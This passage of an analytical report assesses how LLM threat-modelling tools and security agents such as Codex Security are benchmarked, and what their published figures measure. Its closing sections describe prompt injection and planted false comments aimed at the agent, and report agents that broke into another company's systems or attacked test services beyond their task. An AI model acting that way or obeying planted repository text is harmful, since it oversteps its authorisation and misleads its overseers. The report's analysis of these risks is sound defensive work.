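ThreMoLIA never examines the code, so it would produce much the same threats for a bank with the same diagram and documentation as VulnBank but none of the 63 flaws. ThreMoLIA's score therefore measures how many common mistakes its threats anticipate. That is a reasonable goal for a threat model made before anyone has written the program, but it is different from detecting flaws in a finished one.

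The lists also make some matches easy. INE's *AzureGoat* lists seven weaknesses, including "Storage Account Misconfigurations" and "Identity Misconfigurations", which almost any threat about permissions would match. Ecosyste.ms' *Vulnerable Bank Application* (2025) reproduces VulnBank's list from March 2025, which had 53 entries. The ten AI flaws would bring it to 63. SQL injection and race conditions (errors in handling requests that arrive almost simultaneously) each appear three times, in different parts of the bank. "No session expiration" appears twice, and one entry is just "Information disclosure", a STRIDE category. An expert could match one general threat to several of the 63 entries, so the score may overstate how many distinct threats a tool identified.

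Adamov and colleagues renamed both applications because GPT-5's training data might have included them and their flaws. OpenAI's *GPT-5* gives the model's knowledge cutoff as 30 September 2024. The risk is small for VulnBank, whose public repository dates from February 2025. AzureGoat's repository dates from August 2022, according to Ecosyste.ms' *AzureGoat* (2022), and its combination of cloud services might identify it even under another name. This is another reason why the perfect score on AzureGoat is weak evidence.

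The extra documentation for VulnBank may also have hinted at flaws, though this is a smaller concern. VulnBank's README describes features and flaws on the same page, and one of the listed features, a password reset with a three-digit PIN, is itself a flaw. The paper describes the additions only as project documentation, so a reader can't tell how many such hints remained after the researchers removed the list of flaws.

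The most serious limitation is that Adamov and colleagues did not count invalid threats. They reason that ThreMoLIA's last step removes invented threats, and that any other threat that fits a framework such as STRIDE is valid even if the application has no matching flaw. The JPMorgan experts were stricter and rejected about a third of the threats in the drafts they reviewed. Adamov and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to report precision in a later paper.

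The researchers were also testing their own tool, and matching a threat to a flaw takes judgement. An expert who knew which tool had produced each threat might have been slightly more generous to one tool. This could change the result for a few flaws, but it is unlikely to account for a gap of 23.

Like the Auspex evaluation, the ThreMoLIA comparison doesn't include a baseline in which the same model, GPT-5, is given a plain prompt. ThreMoLIA's lead over a template could therefore come from its retrieval and checks or from GPT-5 alone.

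### What repetition adds

The two set-ups with documentation covered 54 and 52 flaws, and 58 together, so they had

54 + 52 − 58 = 48

in common. Six flaws turned up only with less documentation and four only with more. Adding information therefore lost some flaws as well as gaining others.

These figures understate how much ThreMoLIA's output varies. Each combines three runs, though the paper does not explain how, and a single run may well have covered fewer flaws. The documentation also changed, so the figures can't show what identical runs would have produced.

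Repeated runs may only help up to a point. The two set-ups missed 9 and 11 of the 63 flaws. If each had missed flaws at random, they would have missed about 1.6 of the same flaws (9 × 11 / 63), but they had five in common. The numbers are small, but the overlap suggests that some flaws are hard for this tool every time. A person or a different kind of tool might find those sooner than another run would.

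Better evidence on the effect of repeating runs comes from programs that use language models to look for flaws in code. The task is different, but it also produces a list that somebody has to review. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes ten runs with identical settings on Pillow, an image-processing library for Python. Together they produced 243 distinct findings, of which only 56 appeared in every run. The average run produced about 134. On average, three runs combined found 76% of the total, and five found 86%.

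All ten runs started from the same possible flaws, and nearly all the differences arose because the model called something a flaw in one run and a false alarm in another. ThreMoLIA's last step involves a similar judgement, so a valid threat could be kept in one run and dropped in the next. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), an average run found between 68% and 91% of the confirmed flaws that the same model found across two runs combined, depending on the model. ThreMoLIA's two set-ups found an average of 53 of the 58 threats they found between them, also 91%, though each had three runs in which to find them.

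Combining the results of several runs also combines their mistakes. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), from a company that sells a code scanner, compares the results of five runs per model with that scanner's findings.

| Reports | Distinct, over five runs | In all five runs | In only one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a scanner finding | 158 | 134 | Not given |
| Match nothing | 161 | 22 | 80 |

These figures imply that an average run contained about 71 of the unmatched reports and at least 138 of the matched ones. Reading all five runs instead of one would add about 90 unmatched reports and at most 20 matched ones. Some unmatched reports are probably real flaws that the scanner missed, but a team that runs a tool several times could sensibly review recurring entries first and those that appeared only once last.

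### Scoring by category in ACSE-Eval

Planted flaws are mostly familiar mistakes in small applications. *ACSE-Eval* (Munshi, Pathak and colleagues, 2025) used 100 designs for systems on Amazon's cloud service, AWS, which together involve 146 AWS services. An engineer produced each design with the help of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a second engineer reviewed it, and two security engineers wrote its threat model. The dataset took more than 2,500 hours of expert work, or about 25 hours per design.

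They gave six models the code that sets up each system, with or without the code that draws its diagram, and with or without three worked examples. They excluded Claude 3.5 Sonnet because it had helped make the designs. GPT-4.1 did best with both the diagram code and the examples, and all the scores below come from that set-up.

| What the threat model had to name | Possible answers | Recall |
|---|---|---|
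| STRIDE categories | 6 | 98.7% |
| OWASP Top 10 categories | 10 | 90.0% |
| AWS services | 146 across the dataset | 56.0% |
| MITRE ATT&CK techniques | Hundreds | 49.9% |
| Types of flaw in the CWE catalogue | Hundreds | 39.1% |

Munshi and colleagues define the STRIDE, OWASP and ATT&CK scores as the share of reference threats that the model captured, but they do not say what counts as capturing one. The scores suggest that the program compared labels. Whether a model found a threat does not depend on which catalogue an expert uses to classify it, so the same answers should not capture 98.7% of threats by one catalogue and 49.9% by another. Munshi and colleagues also describe the low ATT&CK scores as difficulty in classifying codes.

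If so, a model can get full marks on STRIDE without finding any particular threat. The six examples in the first STRIDE table for the office assistant cover all six categories, so they would score 100%, slightly more than GPT-4.1, although none of them mentions the hostile email. A bare list of the six category names would score the same. Doing this with ATT&CK would take a list of hundreds of techniques.

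The 49.9% is therefore the more informative score, but it is a poor estimate of how many threats the model missed, because a model could describe a threat correctly but give it a neighbouring code, or name the right technique but attach it to the wrong part of the system. The score for AWS services is useful because a developer needs to know where a threat applies. GPT-4.1 named only 56% of the services in the reference, even though the set-up code already contains their names.

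Examples did not help every model. Claude 3.5 Haiku's STRIDE score fell from 57.6% to 19.6% when the prompt included three examples as well as the diagram code. Munshi and colleagues attribute such drops to more invented content. That is possible, but almost any list of invented threats would still cover several of the six categories, so the scoring program may have been unable to read the format of some answers.

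They also converted each whole threat model into a list of numbers and compared it with the list for the expert's threat model, much as sentence transformers compare single threats. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 0.825 out of 1. Two long documents about the same system would score fairly high even if they disagreed about its main threat, so the score doesn't measure how many threats the language model found.

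Comparing threats one at a time can give much lower figures. *AegisShield* (2025) reports on a tool that generated 540 threats for each of 15 case studies, over 30 repeated batches. The number that passed a similarity threshold of 0.7 ranged from 32 (6%) to 254 (47%) per case study. Differences in how the case studies worded their threats probably explain part of that range.

### What a long list costs to review

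Neither Adamov and colleagues nor Munshi and colleagues report precision, so a tool could have improved its score in either test by listing more threats. In a hypothetical example, a system has 20 real threats, and one tool produces a short list of threats while another produces a long one. The numbers are invented, except for the truck maker's pace of five minutes per threat.

| | Short list | Long list |
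|---|---|---|
| Threats reported | 25 | 300 |
| Real threats among them | 14 | 19 |
| Recall | 14/20 = 0.70 | 19/20 = 0.95 |
| Precision | 14/25 = 0.56 | 19/300 = 0.06 |
| Review time | About 2 hours | 25 hours |
| Review time per real threat | 9 minutes | 79 minutes |

The last row is the time per entry divided by the precision. The long list has five more real threats and takes 23 more hours to review, or about four and a half hours for each additional threat. The extra review is worthwhile if one of those threats would have let a stranger read every customer's records, but if all five are minor, the team has lost most of a working week.

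The calculation also assumes that the reviewer checks the 300th entry as carefully as the first. If fatigue makes the reviewer overlook three in ten of the real threats on the long list, about 13 remain, fewer than on the short list. The long list would then have lower recall after review, even though it contains more real threats.

Five minutes per threat is at best an average. Mbaka and Tuma note that a practitioner can quickly accept SQL injection against an exposed web page, but may need to go back to the diagram, the requirements and the catalogues to assess a threat specific to the system. The threats that a team most needs a tool to find probably take longer to assess.

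Generating a list of threats costs very little compared with reviewing it. *ThreatForest* (2026), which describes a tool that builds attack trees from a program's files, reports that an average run took 9.2 minutes and cost $7.78, while a single request to the same model took 6.9 minutes and cost $1.33. Combining the results of several runs would still be inexpensive, but each additional entry would take more of the reviewers' time.

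### A fair test on a very large system

No test so far has used a system the size of Kubernetes. GPT-5 accepts at most 400,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, far too few for all of Kubernetes' code. A tool would have to choose what to read, and it could miss a threat by not opening the relevant file. The tests on the two practice applications and the cloud designs did not measure how well a tool makes that choice, because their inputs were small enough to supply whole.

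Tools should be tested against real flaws that became public after the model's training ended. *OpenAnt* (2026) warns that models may have memorised public test sets, and cites work in which they did substantially worse on flaws from real projects than on artificial ones. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) addresses memorisation by using 50 vulnerable functions whose flaws were not public before the model's cutoff. The 2019 and 2022 Kubernetes audits are too old, but the 2025 audit came after GPT-5's cutoff and could be used to test that model.

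The reference also needs to include flaws that lie between components, such as Kubernetes' unenforced network policies, and to score them separately, because a tool could reach an overall recall of 90% without finding any of them. Repeated entries, such as VulnBank's three for SQL injection, should count once unless the tool has to identify each location.

Researchers can estimate a tool's precision by reviewing a random sample of the threats it reports. If a tool reports 2,000 threats, reviewing them all at five minutes each would take 167 hours. Reviewing a sample of 100 would take just over eight hours and give the precision to within about ten percentage points. Two experts from outside the tool's team should judge each entry without knowing which tool produced it, and the researchers should publish how often the experts disagreed.

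It would be fairer still to give every list the same review time and count the distinct serious threats that reviewers confirm. In the invented example, a reviewer could finish the short list in two hours and find its 14 real threats. In the same time, a reviewer of the long list would get through 25 entries and, if they were in random order, find one or two. A tool that listed its most important threats first would rightly do much better. The same test could include human teams, with their analysis time counted, as well as the rule-based tool and a single plain request to the same model.

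The researchers should run each language-model tool several times with identical settings, so that readers can see the average run as well as the combined result. They should also keep every output, because they may not be able to produce it again. OpenAI's *Deprecations* schedules older versions of GPT-5 for removal from the company's developer service on 11 December 2026, and the May test probably used one of them.

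## A coding agent that builds a threat model from source code

Most of the tools described so far need somebody to describe the system first. A coding agent can read the program and write the description itself, and may include parts that a person drawing a diagram would forget. In October 2025, OpenAI announced such an agent, Aardvark, which ran on its GPT-5 model. The agent has been called Codex Security since 6 March 2026, according to a later note in OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark*.

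In December 2026 the agent was still a research preview for customers on certain paid ChatGPT plans, who run its cloud scans through a plugin called Daybreak Defense Factory, according to OpenAI's *Codex Security*. Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersécurité : OpenAI enrichit Daybreak de deux outils d’IA pour traquer les failles* (2026) reports that OpenAI presented Defense Factory on 12 November as part of Daybreak, its range of security products. OpenAI's help page doesn't name the model used for the scans. They come with access to Daybreak Blue, the tier for common defensive work, and OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* lists GPT-6 Sol as the example model for that tier, so the scans probably use GPT-6 Sol or a similar model.

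### From a repository to a proposed fix

The agent works on a repository, which holds a program's code and the history of changes to it. Each recorded change is a commit.

1. The agent reads the repository and writes a threat model covering attackers' entry points, trust boundaries, sensitive data and the most important parts of the code.
2. It searches past commits for flaws, starting with the newest. This can take several hours.
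3. It tries to trigger each suspected flaw in an isolated environment.
4. It proposes a fix, which changes nothing until a person accepts it.
5. People review the findings and correct the threat model.
6. The agent judges each new commit against the repository and the threat model, and repeats steps 3 and 4 for anything it suspects.

The fifth step comes rather late, because OpenAI's *Codex Security setup* tells users to review the threat model after the first scan has finished, and edits affect only later scans. The agent therefore searches the program's history using an unchecked draft. A team that corrects a serious mistake in the draft should probably repeat the first scan.

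The threat model can be very short. The sample in OpenAI's *Improving the threat model* has four sentences. They describe a public service for changing accounts, its inputs and the two internal services it relies on, then list login checks, uploaded files and trust between services as priorities for the agent. The sample lists no threats, decisions or accepted risks. It mainly answers one of Shostack's four questions, "What are we working on?", and the scan then deals with what can go wrong.

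For the office assistant, a draft in this style might correctly describe an internal service that retrieves company mail and documents and sends them to a hosted model, and recommend checking sign-in and document permissions. But the mail server is a separate product, and nothing in the assistant's own code shows that strangers can write to the store. A good model might guess this, but an engineer who adds one sentence about it gives the agent a definite reason to treat the retrieved text as hostile.

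Anthropic sells a similar tool, Claude Security, which has been in public beta for business customers since April 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Security* explains that the tool uses a threat model, which the customer can edit, to decide which findings are worth reporting. Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand* adds that Claude derives this threat model from past vulnerabilities as well as from the code. Past vulnerabilities are a sensible addition because they show where the team tends to make mistakes. Google Cloud's *CodeMender overview* describes Google's CodeMender as an agent that finds, verifies and fixes flaws, so it overlaps most with the later steps.

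### What the published figures measure

OpenAI has published several results for its agent, and they measure quite different things.

| Result | What OpenAI counted | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 92% of flaws found | Known and planted flaws in selected test repositories, October 2025 | The number of flaws, and the false alarms |
| 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings | The agent's findings in 1.2 million commits over 30 days, March 2026 | How many were real |
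| False alarms down by over 50%, exaggerated severity by over 90% | Changes during the private trial | The rates before and after |
| 70,000 findings marked as fixed by people, and over 500,000 judged fixed automatically | Customers' repositories, to June 2026 | The total number of findings |
| 19.5% of findings reproduced, and 0.81% false alarms after testing | OpenAI's own systems, 2026 | How many of the other findings were real |

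The 92% figure measures recall, and no precision figure accompanies it. The March figures come from OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview*, which treats the low rate of critical findings, about one in 1,500 commits, as evidence that the agent produces few false alarms. A tool that missed most critical flaws would also have a low rate. The improvements are hard to interpret too, because false alarms could have fallen from 80% of findings to 39%, which would still make the tool unpleasant to use, or from 10% to 4%.

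The most informative results come from a security drive inside OpenAI that involved more than 250 people, described in *The defender’s window is closing*. Of 1,000 findings, the agents reproduced 195. If the 0.81% false-positive rate refers to the reproduced findings, fewer than two of the 195 were false, which would be excellent precision. The other 805 are harder to classify because a test can fail when the program lacks a component it needs to run, and OpenAI had to work on distinguishing these failures from incorrect findings. The early severity labels were also too broad, and 37% of findings were duplicates.

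Judgements by people outside the company are better evidence that the findings matter. OpenAI's *Daybreak* reports that Patch the Planet, a project with the security firm Trail of Bits, produced 1,885 issues and 661 fixes across 65 open-source projects, and that maintainers had accepted 458 of the fixes (69%). Those results came from expert review as well as AI-assisted research. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that an early search of the Firefox browser with GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model for approved customers, found 81 unknown flaws that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated high severity. Irregular, an outside security lab, found that model broadly similar to OpenAI's general one except on long tasks. These results concern how well the models find and exploit flaws.

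None of these figures measures whether the threat model is complete or correct. An agent can find many flaws even with a poor threat model, because some flaws are dangerous in almost any program. Seven of the 15 examples in OpenAI's March announcement are memory-handling errors, which an agent could recognise without knowing what the software is for.

A mistake in the threat model can also be hard to see in the results. Suppose the draft lists a page as reachable only from the office network, when anyone on the internet can reach it. The agent finds a real flaw in the page and reproduces it, but ranks it low. The team could then leave its most urgent problem until next month without any figure in the table changing.

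ACSE-Eval comes closer to measuring this by comparing threat models drafted from set-up code with those written by experts, but it tested older models without this agent's tools. To test Codex Security directly, researchers could ask the people who run a system to list its entry points and trust boundaries, then count how many appear in the agent's draft. They could then scan the same repository with no threat model, with the draft and with a corrected version to measure how much the threat model helps in finding flaws.

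### What code shows and what it hides

Source code can be more reliable than people's descriptions of it. One flaw that OpenAI reported was in a program that connected to Elasticsearch, a search database, without checking the server's identity. An attacker on the network could pose as the database, read what the program sent and return false results. An engineer interviewed about the connection would probably have described it as encrypted, and a diagram would have shown it as an ordinary arrow. Both would have been misleading because they left out the disabled identity check, which is visible in the code.

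A stranger might phone the office assistant's help desk, claim to be an employee who has lost a phone, and ask for a new login. The code shows that only help desk staff can reset a login, which is correct. Staff might call the employee back on a known number or just ask for a date of birth, but the procedure they follow may exist only in a training course. The agent could therefore examine every line of the reset function and find nothing wrong.

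The code also shows little about business goals. Merger plans and the canteen menu may sit in the same kind of folder behind the same permission check, though leaking the merger plans could ruin the company. Suppliers' systems appear in the code only as addresses to which the program sends requests. The code that calls the hosted model does not show how long the supplier keeps the text or which of its staff can read it.

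Source code also often doesn't show the reasons for past decisions. A developer who has never heard of EchoLeak, or a coding agent asked to simplify the program, might see no need for the function that removes outside addresses from the assistant's answers and delete it. A weakness may also remain in the code because the company accepted the risk. Commit messages sometimes explain such choices. Some Kubernetes teams keep the threat model as text beside the code, where an agent can read the reasons recorded in it.

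OpenAI's instructions for agents allow for much of this. An earlier set, *security-threat-model*, tells the agent to support each claim about the architecture with evidence from the repository. Before finishing, the agent must ask the user one to three questions about missing context, such as who uses the service, how exposed it is to the internet and how sensitive its data is. If nobody answers, it has to state which assumptions remain and how they affect its priorities. These are the right kind of questions, but three are not many for a large company. A team could easily add one about procedures and one about suppliers.

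Other records can fill some of the gaps. OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook* recommends building an inventory from cloud records, deployment settings and lists of who owns each service. Such an inventory would probably catch the mistake about the office network. It also matters because the repository may not match what is running. OpenAI found that some merged fixes had not yet reached all its machines.

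### Detecting changes that should reopen the threat model

An agent that reads every commit could check each one against some rows of the office assistant's trigger register. For example, the commit that adds the mail tool contains code that sends text to an outside address, which contradicts the recorded assumption that the assistant can answer only the employee who asked.

However, OpenAI describes the commit scans as a search for vulnerabilities, and a well-written mail tool might not contain any. The agent could correctly approve the code and still miss the trigger. To detect it, the team would have to ask the agent which statements in the threat model each commit makes false. Such an agent seems well able to do this, but the figures above do not measure how reliably it would.

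| Event | What appears in the repository |
|---|---|
| Developers add a mail tool | New code that sends text outside the company |
| Developers choose a new model version | A different version name in the settings, if they keep them there |
| The supplier changes the model behind the same name | Nothing |
| An administrator connects another mailbox on a settings page | Usually nothing |
| Researchers publish an attack on a similar product | Nothing |
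| Officials confirm a weakness in current cryptography | Nothing, although the agent could then list where the code uses it |
| The employee who checks document labels leaves | Nothing |

Even for the visible events, the agent would have to raise very few false alerts. Suppose developers make 5,000 commits a year, ten of which break an assumption. The agent catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The team gets 109 alerts, of which nine are real, and spends about 27 hours reviewing them at 15 minutes each. These numbers are invented, but most commits in any project are irrelevant to the threat model, so even a small error rate produces mostly false alerts. The team could reduce the work by checking only commits that add a connection, a data store or a permission.

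Under OpenAI's *threat-model*, a newer set of open-source instructions, an agent normally reuses a saved draft only if it belongs to the same version of the repository. If a person has supplied a threat model, the agent leaves it unchanged until someone asks for a revision. This keeps the agent from overwriting people's corrections, but it also means that the threat models with the most human knowledge are the most likely to go out of date. A team could have the agent write a fresh draft every month and compare it with the corrected version, though some of the differences would come from variation between runs rather than changes in the program.

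### Threats to the agent itself

Like the office assistant, Codex Security is exposed to prompt injection because it reads text that strangers may have written, including contributed code, comments, documentation and bug reports. In its newer instructions, OpenAI tells the agent to treat a repository's contents as data to analyse, and not to let them change its task or direct it to another target. This precaution is reasonable, but it is itself an instruction to a language model, so David C's warning about prompt injection applies to it too.

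A false statement may be harder to defend against than a hostile instruction. Suppose a contributor adds a comment that another service has already checked all the data reaching a certain function. The comment contains no instruction, but if the agent accepts it, the agent will add a false trust boundary to the threat model and rank flaws in that function lower. Treating the comment as data rather than as an instruction does not help, because the agent reads the repository to learn such facts. The agent should record the claim as an unconfirmed assumption until it has seen the code that does the checking.

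An insider could get the same result more simply by editing the threat model to steer the agent away from part of the program. Companies should control who can edit the threat model and keep a history of changes, as they do for the code.

The agent also has access to sensitive information. On a developer's own machine, it runs with the developer's permissions and doesn't pause for approval, according to OpenAI's *Scaling cyber defenders with Daybreak*, which advises removing unrelated credentials before running it. Its reports can contain source code and descriptions of unfixed flaws, so they should be kept private. If the agent posts a finding on a proposed change in a public repository, anyone can read it before the fix is ready.

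Testing suspected flaws is also dangerous because the agent runs attacks. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while pursuing a task in a test environment. OpenAI later surrounded a difficult task with deliberately vulnerable services and counted how often a model attacked them. Riley reports that GPT-6 Cyber did so in 0.07% of runs, against 5.51% for its predecessor, and in none once it had safety instructions. At 0.07%, a thousand independent runs would have about an even chance of including at least one attack. Ordinary repositories are presumably less likely to prompt such attacks than that test, but customers who use other models cannot assume the same rate. A test environment with no route to other systems would protect them whichever model they use.
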